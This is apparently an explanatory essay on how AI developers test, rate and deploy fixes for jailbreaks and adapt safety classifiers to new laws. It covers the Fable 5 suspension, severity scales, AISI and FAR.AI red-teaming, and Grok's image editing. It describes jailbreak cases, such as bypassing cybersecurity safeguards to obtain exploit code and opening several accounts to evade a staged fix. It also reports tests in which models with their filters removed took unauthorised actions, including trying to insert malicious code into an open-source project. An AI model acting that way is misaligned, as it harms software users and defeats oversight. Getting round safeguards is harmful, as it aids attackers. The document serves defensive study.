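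A company can reasonably require less evidence to withdraw a change than to release it, because withdrawing a harmless update delays the company's work a little, while launching on a lucky early result gives everyone an unproven change. This has limits. A company that monitors 20 independent measurements at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and staff who see alarms all the time will stop reacting to them.

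### Why a jailbreak fix suits an A/B test badly

In most A/B tests, the control group only misses a possible improvement for a while. When the change is a jailbreak fix, the control group keeps a weakness that the company already knows about, and anyone in that group can still exploit it. If the weakness lets people get help with something like a biological weapon, leaving it open to get a cleaner measurement is hard to justify.

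Attackers also don't have to stay in the group they were assigned to. If half of all accounts have the fix, someone who opens five accounts has a 97% chance that at least one lacks it:

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

Even when 90% of accounts have the fix, an attacker with ten accounts has a 65% chance that at least one lacks it. Some accounts also lack the fix until a staged rollout ends, so a company should move through the stages much faster for a jailbreak fix than for a change of tone.

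Switching accounts also distorts the result. Suppose 100 attackers, half in each group, all use a jailbreak that the fix blocks. The 50 who are blocked open new accounts until they get one without the fix. The test then records 100 successful attackers in the control group and none in the other, so the fix looks perfect even though it hasn't stopped anyone. Once every account has the fix, switching no longer works and the attackers will look for a new jailbreak. The test doesn't measure how long that will take them.

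A/B tests rely on large numbers of people acting independently, but attackers are few and copy each other's methods. One group with many accounts can produce most of the attacks in either arm of the test, and random assignment can't balance that out. The company can also count only the successful attacks it detects, so in the results, a jailbreak that its monitoring misses looks the same as no jailbreak.

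An A/B test can still measure how much a fix disrupts ordinary users, as long as both groups have some protection. A company might keep a broad emergency filter for one group and give the other a narrower replacement, then compare how often each filter blocks harmless work. False positives were a serious problem with Anthropic's Fable 5. Attackers may look for accounts with the narrower filter, so the company should check that this filter stops the known attacks before starting the test.

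### Replayed attacks and shadow mode

Developers can make that check without exposing any users to the new system by replaying stored attacks through it. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information out of a model. They used only attempts by people whose exchanges were not in the filter's training data, so the filter couldn't do well just by recognising someone's style. They counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may make attacks look less successful than they were.

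If a filter caught all 7,000 stored attempts, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its miss rate at about 0.04%. That limit is optimistic because many attempts by the same person are variations on one idea, not independent trials. It also applies only to attacks like the stored ones, so a replay can confirm that a company has fixed a known weakness but can't find new ones.

Shadow mode measures how the filter would treat ordinary traffic, which replayed attacks can't show. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate of their final version by running it in shadow mode on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting December 1, 2025. Stored prompts are a poor substitute for live traffic. The researchers had set two earlier versions to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries, but on live traffic one refused nearly twice as many requests as the other.

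This method needs no control group, since the old and new filters run on the same requests. A service receiving 10 million requests a day would collect enough traffic in about seven minutes to detect a doubling of the block rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. Running the test for at least a week would still be wise, because people ask different things at night and at weekends. Someone also has to read a sample of the flagged requests, since the count alone doesn't show how many were harmless.

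A filter in shadow mode protects nobody. Its catch rate will probably fall once it goes live, because attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter until it blocks them. A month of testing is also far too long while a jailbreak is spreading. A company facing one can immediately apply a broad rule to everyone, test a narrower filter in shadow mode, and switch to that filter when the results are good enough. Until then, the broad rule will also block some legitimate requests from ordinary users.

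## How companies have responded to jailbreaks in live systems

Anthropic did something similar in June 2026. Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, it switched the model off for everyone. It then brought the model back with a new filter, which targeted the reported jailbreak but also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify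 nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| Friday, June 12 | The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models |
| Friday, June 26 | The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
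| Tuesday, June 30 | The government lifted the controls |
| Wednesday, July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new classifier |

Anthropic's account doesn't date Amazon's report, so the time from report to suspension is unclear. But Fable 5 had been public for only about three days before the suspension, which limits how long anyone outside could have misused the technique. The suspension ended that exposure, and the new classifier arrived nearly three weeks later. Customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had no fixed date for its return, though Anthropic promised to restore access as quickly as possible.

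The order didn't fit the problem well because it sorted users by nationality, while a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American attackers would have kept their access while harmless users abroad lost theirs. The suspension stopped the technique more completely than the order required, but only because Anthropic couldn't sort users that way. A company can restrict a model to approved users at short notice only if it already has the information to identify them.

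### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still provide information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind it or a separate result for reworded versions of the attack, and the two results could differ a lot. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the best filter let through about 16 times as many attacks after the attackers changed how they disguised them. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported vulnerability, but much weaker evidence that it fixed similar ones.

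Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards from before and after the fix. According to Anthropic, they agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gives no score and doesn't describe the tests. Its account is also a little odd, because it means the government's own evaluators thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order.

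Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. The original filters were already strict. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article from that June, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 before its suspension because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On a benchmark called ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score didn't measure Fable 5's own ability. Benchmarks are harder and more unusual than most people's work, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer fallbacks.

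Anthropic promised to keep refining the cybersecurity classifier so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests. The changes may resemble those to its biology classifier, which Anthropic narrowed in August but which still blocks content with both harmless and harmful uses, plus a safety margin.

### What the safety margin covers

Much of computer security is dual use, meaning that the same skill helps attackers and defenders. For example, scanning a company's code for flaws can help the company repair them or help a criminal break in. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block, divided into four categories.

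| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
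| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests, which makes certain jailbreaks less dangerous. A user who fools the classifier slightly may get only an answer from inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and it classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor, including Amazon's.

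Under this scheme, finding a flaw is low-risk if other models could have found it and high-risk otherwise. This boundary is very difficult to enforce because nobody can be sure which applies until someone has found the flaw and tried the other models on it. The classifier has to predict the answer from the request and the code, which is probably one reason Anthropic made the margin so wide.

The July fix therefore also disrupted some work that Anthropic wants to allow. For example, the new classifier interrupts debugging more often, although debugging is on Anthropic's list of benign uses. Those users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so the interruption matters little on an easy task, but it matters more on a difficult one that they had chosen Fable 5 to handle.

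### How serious was Amazon's jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but to none of the capabilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

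These tests are strong evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a more ambitious user could have obtained with the same technique. The comparison Anthropic describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and a bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on difficult ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The trade publication Techzine agreed with Anthropic in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, calling the jailbreak minor at most, but it admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

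Anthropic says Amazon's report triggered the order but doesn't explain the government's reasoning. A defence of the order has to start from what officials could have known on June 12. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Techzine also cites a claim that Mythos had helped the US National Security Agency break into classified systems within hours. Only the safeguards kept the public from using such capabilities, and Amazon had reported that someone got past them within days of the launch.

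Officials couldn't have learned quickly whether the vulnerability was narrow. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over roughly the next two weeks, and there was no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before a government steps in, so a short suspension was a defensible precaution. The order also covered Mythos 5, which is harder to explain because only vetted partners could use that model and it didn't depend on the safeguards Amazon had bypassed. The government may have been worried about foreign access to the model's capabilities in general.

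On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that this jailbreak was minor. That makes the order easier to justify as a first response than as a reason to keep Fable 5 offline until July. On June 26, while the model was still suspended, the Washington national security think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the government set up a standing process to collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond in proportion. It also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground.

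### The draft severity scale

Anthropic responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff first score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
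|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give an attacker the same help | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
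| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models, and a jailbreak can rate very differently on the two. One jailbreak might require exceptional skill at prompting but produce work that would impress a professional hacker, while another might be trivial to use but help only beginners.

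Call the four scores $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$, in the order of the table. The initial level is

$$L_{\text{initial}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g = 0 \\ \text{the level assigned to } g + b + w + d & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

and the final level must satisfy $L_{\text{final}} \ge L_{\text{initial}}$. Staff can therefore raise the computed level but never lower it. Anthropic lists several grounds for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced one exceptionally dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may become worse in combination with other known weaknesses. Or it may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, so a jailbreak that the company can't patch quickly may get a higher rating than an otherwise identical one that it can.

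Anthropic's appendix applies the scale to Log4Shell, a real flaw in a common piece of Java software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In the example, a jailbreak makes a model find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain is above zero, so staff also score the other axes. If the jailbreak can find only this flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, which lowers the total. Staff could still raise the final level, because the listed grounds for doing so include a new flaw of this kind in widely deployed software.

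If someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is 0 because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The scoring stops there and the result is CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers have better tools today.

By the same rule, Amazon's bypass would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce everything in the report. Anthropic had just lost its main product for nearly three weeks, so it had a clear motive to design a scale that gives the bypass behind the suspension a zero. Still, the principle is reasonable, because suspending a model for giving help that a dozen other models also give does little to slow attackers.

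The rule against lowering a level stops a company from reducing an inconvenient result at the end. It has less effect on the scores used to calculate the level, which also depend on judgment. If a company scores capability gain as 0, the process ends at the first step. Someone outside the company would need to check at least that score before a government could rely on the result.

Comparing each jailbreak to whatever else is available has a further problem. If one developer protects its models badly, attackers can get the same help there, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model gets a lower score. That score accurately reflects the extra danger from one jailbreak. But if every company scored jailbreaks this way, each could point to the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry.

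Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The promise sets no deadline for confirming the severity or for finishing the mitigations. In the Fable 5 case, the review with Amazon and the government lasted about two weeks, although Anthropic was presumably working on the classifier at the same time.

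### An industry version and a rival score

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a similar proposal, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new one.

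The forum also uses four components: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It scores each from 0 to 3. The first two give a severity rating and the other two a likelihood rating, and these two ratings combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain is again the most important component, and it can set both a maximum and a minimum for the final rating.

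The top scores have more concrete definitions than in Anthropic's draft. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it lets the model carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards. It scores 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated areas, such as discovering vulnerabilities and writing malware. Two companies would probably agree more easily on these scores than on what counts as expert-level output. The forum also stresses that companies should still handle a jailbreak with a score of zero under their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

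The companies have not settled on this as their standard. The forum invited comments on version 1.0 until December 21 and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

A scoring system from the bug bounty programme 0DIN starts from a different idea of what makes a jailbreak important. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts the share of vendors and the share of models that a technique affects, the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to, and the average quality of the answers. Its example is a technique that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality:

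$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.667 + 0.3 \times 0.8) \approx 6.95$$

None of the four terms measures whether the answers help an attacker do anything new. A trick that made every chatbot explain Log4Shell could get a high score from 0DIN and a zero from Anthropic. 0DIN's number is more useful for ranking techniques that many developers need to fix, and the CJS level is more useful for deciding whether a jailbreak needs an immediate response, even at night.

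### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

A company has to know about a jailbreak before it can score or fix it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic began taking reports of potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. The programme excludes techniques that only make Claude reveal its system prompts, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

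*Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on Spanish security researcher Chema Alonso's blog El lado del mal, describes the programme as a welcome change in how the industry treats jailbreaks. It notes that ChatGPT's bug bounty still excluded them. Companies had good reason to treat a rude or embarrassing answer differently from a software flaw. That reason is much weaker for a model that can write working exploits, because a jailbreak then directly gives an attacker new abilities.

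AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions Russian cybercriminals who have already used jailbreaks for hacking, and argues that the present arrangements for disclosure don't work. Amazon's report is one example of how they can fail. It led to a government order before Anthropic had a fix ready, even though Amazon was Anthropic's partner in Glasswing, the programme that gives vetted organisations access to Mythos models. Anthropic has since promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

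### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

In OpenAI's recent case, by contrast, government testers found the main weaknesses before launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps.

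OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final configuration worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. A company that wants outsiders to check a patch has to give them exactly the same model, filters and settings that users will get.

OpenAI moved more cautiously with the next release, GPT-5.6. Techzine reported around the end of June that the company was holding the model back from the public and planned to release it in stages, apparently in reaction to the Fable 5 affair. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reports that OpenAI had spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks and planned to continue them after launch. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's staff reproduce it, mitigate it and test again.

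According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, AISI nevertheless found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, and OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. OpenAI's claim covers only those attacks, and the repeated discoveries suggest that a broader claim would not be justified. If OpenAI was patching between rounds, AISI still found universal jailbreaks after each set of patches.

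Like Anthropic, OpenAI responded by blocking more. It says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those on earlier models. Some of the blocked activity was harmless, so the safeguards don't necessarily prevent ten times as much harm. OpenAI expected some friction for legitimate users and gave them a button to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Anthropic's apps make that switch automatically, while OpenAI's approach interrupts users but lets them choose whether to switch.

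This caution at several companies affected security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, a programme that places fewer restrictions on approved defenders. One tier, Daybreak Blue, offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity filters. The other, Daybreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for confirming that exploits work and for advanced vulnerability research.

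Checking who the user is could prevent some false positives that a better classifier can't. A penetration tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart. Anthropic likewise says in its list that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who does it and with what authorisation. The approval process then becomes the weak point instead of the filter, since anyone who steals or fraudulently obtains a trusted account no longer needs a jailbreak.

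### When testers switch the filters off

AISI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were quite different from its jailbreak tests, though the findings are sometimes hard to distinguish. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models, with internet access and with the cybersecurity misuse filters disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both took unauthorised actions. In the most serious incident, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

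On August 4, OpenAI (2026) issued a statement about incidents that two outside testing partners had identified. It stressed that nobody had bypassed the safeguards of a public product, because the testers had deliberately removed them to see what the models could do. It said that lowered safeguards and other test settings, combined with more capable models, had allowed activity to go beyond the intended limits of the tests. It concluded that companies and outside evaluators needed to work together more closely.

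This distinction is fair, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's fixes for jailbreaks work. They do suggest what could happen if a jailbreak disabled the same filters on an agent with internet access. They are also relevant to trusted-access programmes, because an approved user of an unfiltered model relies on the model's training and limits on its tools to constrain what it does.

### Comparing live safeguards from outside

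Most of the evidence so far comes from the developers or from tests of a single model. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and published the results on July 29, four weeks after Fable 5's return. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI explains that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which makes companies hard to compare.

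*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test that combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks per model. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of the test's five areas.

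| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The results, which came from an outside group, support Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims that their safeguards stop known attacks. They also show that a developer can block published techniques if it puts in the work, since two companies had done so and two hadn't. FAR.AI itself describes the test as a minimum standard, because it used only techniques that any developer could have read about and trained its filters against. AISI's specialists, by contrast, invented new techniques and repeatedly got through GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before launch.

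More recently, the security company Gray Swan has tested 54 models with jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as of November 2026, a single attempt on Google's new Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of succeeding in the chemical test and 6.2% in the biological one. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance in the chemical test was 1.4%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have about even odds of getting past the chemical safeguards after 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can interrupt that sequence if it notices the failed attempts and closes the account, but a filter that checks each request separately can't.

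## Changing behaviour when laws or company policies change

Companies usually know in advance when a new law will take effect, so they have some time to prepare, whereas jailbreaks arrive without warning. China published its rules on humanlike chatbots about three months before they took effect, and the EU adopted its ban on AI-generated intimate images nearly five months ahead. It is difficult, however, to turn a law written for courts into a rule that a filter can apply to a single request within seconds.

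### From a legal text to a working rule

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, describe two cases in which a company may not put a system on the market. Either the company intends the system to produce such material, or the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of a more general system and the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

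This mostly requires a company that runs a general image generator to have safeguards that work. The company doesn't have to remove the capability from the model's weights, because the recitals leave companies free to develop it. The safeguards listed in the recitals include data cleaning and refusal training, as well as several inference-time adjustments, such as guardrails on prompts, content filters and limits on use. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. If someone does get round them, the company now has a legal duty to take reasonable measures to fix the jailbreak.

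Staff then write a testable rule. They cannot apply "reasonable and adequate" to a single request, but the recitals also contain a more usable definition. The ban covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, which the recitals list, or of sexually explicit activity. If two people apply the rule separately to the same request and reach different decisions, it needs another draft.

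The company then has to decide where to make the change. A filter on requests takes little compute, but it doesn't check the finished image, so a harmless-sounding instruction attached to an uploaded photo can still produce a banned image. A classifier that checks the finished image catches more of these cases, but only after the service has used the compute to generate it. If the company can't make either work in time, it can switch off photo editing.

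Staff then test requests close to the boundary, and add the rule's wording, the region and the date to the version record they keep for rollbacks. Rolling back is harder after a legal deadline, because the configuration from November may have become unlawful on December 2. The company therefore needs an earlier version that also satisfies the new rule, or a feature it can turn off.

### Classifiers that read the policy

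A conventional safety classifier learns a policy only from examples labelled according to it, so when the policy changes, developers need new labels and have to retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces the release of an alternative, two open models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each model takes a written policy and a piece of text as separate inputs, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, then gives a decision. Staff change the rule by editing the policy. Mozilla.ai's documentation for the models, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, describes a simple set-up in which the policy is the safeguard model's system prompt and each reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

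OpenAI had already built an internal version, Safety Reasoner. It says this lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the real risks.

Other developers have built similar tools. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify its own forbidden categories and sensitivity threshold, so two customers can use the same running filter under different rules. The systems *RePolicy* (2026) uses for comparison include DynaGuard, which enforces user-defined policies, and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which judges text against supplied criteria.

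### One rule, two versions

Suppose an image service has an old rule that protects only famous people, and has to revise it for the EU ban.

**Version 1:** Block nude or sexual images of public figures.

**Version 2:** Block realistic images of any identifiable real person that show the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks or bare female breasts, or sexually explicit activity, unless the service has that person's explicit consent. Allow cartoons, physically impossible bodies, and images where these parts are covered.

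| Test request | Version 1 | Version 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a photo of an adult colleague into a realistic nude | Allow | Block | The ban protects everyone, not only public figures |
| Draw a prime minister as a naked cartoon with a balloon for a body | Block | Allow | The ban excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies |
| Show a government minister in an ordinary swimsuit | Allow | Allow | The ban excludes partial nudity that leaves intimate parts covered |

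The request for a cartoon is a useful test because staff preparing for a ban tend to look only for things to block. If they had added a sentence about private individuals to version 1, the service would have kept refusing political satire that the ban permits.

*EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a UA.News article relaying Politico's reporting, traces the ban to outrage over images made with the chatbot Grok, including fake ones of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The ban's final text doesn't cover swimsuit pictures like these if they show no intimate parts. A company may still want to block them under its own policy or another law. If so, it should record that reason beside the rule, or someone may later delete the rule because the AI Act doesn't require it.

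Version 2 still blocks requests that are probably outside the ban, such as brightening the background of an existing nude photo. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it doesn't expose more of the person or change the nature of any sexual activity. The service also needs a separate rule for child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent.

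The gpt-oss-safeguard models read only text, so they could apply version 2 to the user's request but not to the picture. To test whether image filters can adapt to a new rule, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps the image the same and changes the policy so that the correct decision flips. One existing filter, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, had an F1 score of 62.5 on one group of policies but 39.5 on a group with different definitions. A filter that enforces version 1 well may therefore enforce version 2 badly.

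### How accurately a classifier follows a written policy

OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the open models gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 46.3% and 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%, though it is presumably far larger than either open model.

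These scores are less alarming than they look. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, the larger model would need to be right on each one with probability

$$0.463^{1/10} \approx 0.93$$

On two sets of single judgements, its F1 scores were 82.9 and 79.3, about level with much bigger systems.

Legal rules are harder, because they have exceptions and define words in their own way. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested models on both difficulties with 1,000 conversations, each judged under three policies of increasing difficulty. For each policy, the model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next have about 29, some of which waive or tighten others. The hardest use rules rewritten around fictional concepts defined in the policy, so the model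 couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, reading the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The test is stricter than most filters need, because a conversation broke five to seven rules on average and a filter that misses one of them still blocks the conversation. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is so large that a company shouldn't expect a model of this size to follow a statute pasted into the policy.

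GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had quoted or denied it. Models also applied exceptions too readily, reacting to a phrase that resembled the exception's condition and missing context that showed the condition wasn't met.

Judging one rule at a time restored most of gpt-oss-safeguard's performance on policies with exceptions. But in that setup the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, and a policy with 29 rules needs 29 judgements. A company can get some of the same benefit with less computation by moving exceptions out of the policy text. In version 2, for example, ordinary software could check for recorded consent before the request reaches the classifier.

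Language models also wrote SafePyramid's conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers. Experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they reviewed, so some of the measured errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, but such mistakes can't explain scores near zero.

### Editing a policy compared with retraining

An edited policy can take effect as soon as staff have tested it. Retraining took 16 to 24 hours in Sangfor's automated system and several weeks for Anthropic's biology classifier. Editing also needs far fewer examples than retraining, because staff can state the rule directly and use examples for testing.

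A retrained classifier is often better once it is ready. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. They also run faster and use less computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing, which adds about 19% to the computing needed for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier would add around 1%.

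OpenAI reduces the delay and cost by screening in stages, as Anthropic does, with Safety Reasoner as the second stage. It also sometimes runs the review while the user is already reading the answer. This keeps the service fast, but the user may see something harmful before the system intervenes, so it is poorly suited to answers that contain dangerous instructions.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) speeds up checking by arranging policies in a tree, with branches for subjects such as privacy and cybersecurity. The classifier first finds the branch that applies, then judges the request under that branch's rules alone. Together the two steps average 240 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for GuardrailAgent's input check. Jev-Guard correctly judged whether requests were safe in 93.72% of 7,033 test cases and found the right place in the tree in 93.10%. Even a well-written rule could therefore not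 be applied in some cases because the classifier chose the wrong branch.

A company facing a legal deadline can use both methods, editing a policy for the first day, then collecting the difficult cases that appear and training a faster classifier on them over the following weeks. Even after a one-sentence edit, staff should rerun the tests for the whole policy, because a language model processes all the rules together and a new exception may change how it applies an old one.

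### Grok's image editing, January 2026

In January 2026 the social network X restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to undress others, including children, in photographs. X first limited access to the editing feature, but TechSpot (2026) reports that this only stopped free users who made the request in a public reply to Grok. People could still edit images on the desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the mobile app, and the separate Grok app hadn't changed.

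On January 14, X announced a broader block. It said in a statement quoted by DW that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. Grok's developer, xAI, had also limited image creation and editing to subscribers, so that anonymous users couldn't abuse the tool. The same day, X's owner Elon Musk asked users whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. That is a strange way to test this safeguard, because every successful attack could create another abusive picture of a real person.

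The next day, the Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the block wasn't working yet. The date of a company's announcement is therefore poor evidence of when a fix took effect, whether for a user trying to get an image removed or a regulator measuring how long the exposure lasted. The public could see what X had changed in the product, but not whether it had done so by editing instructions, adding a filter or retraining the model.

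### Regional switches

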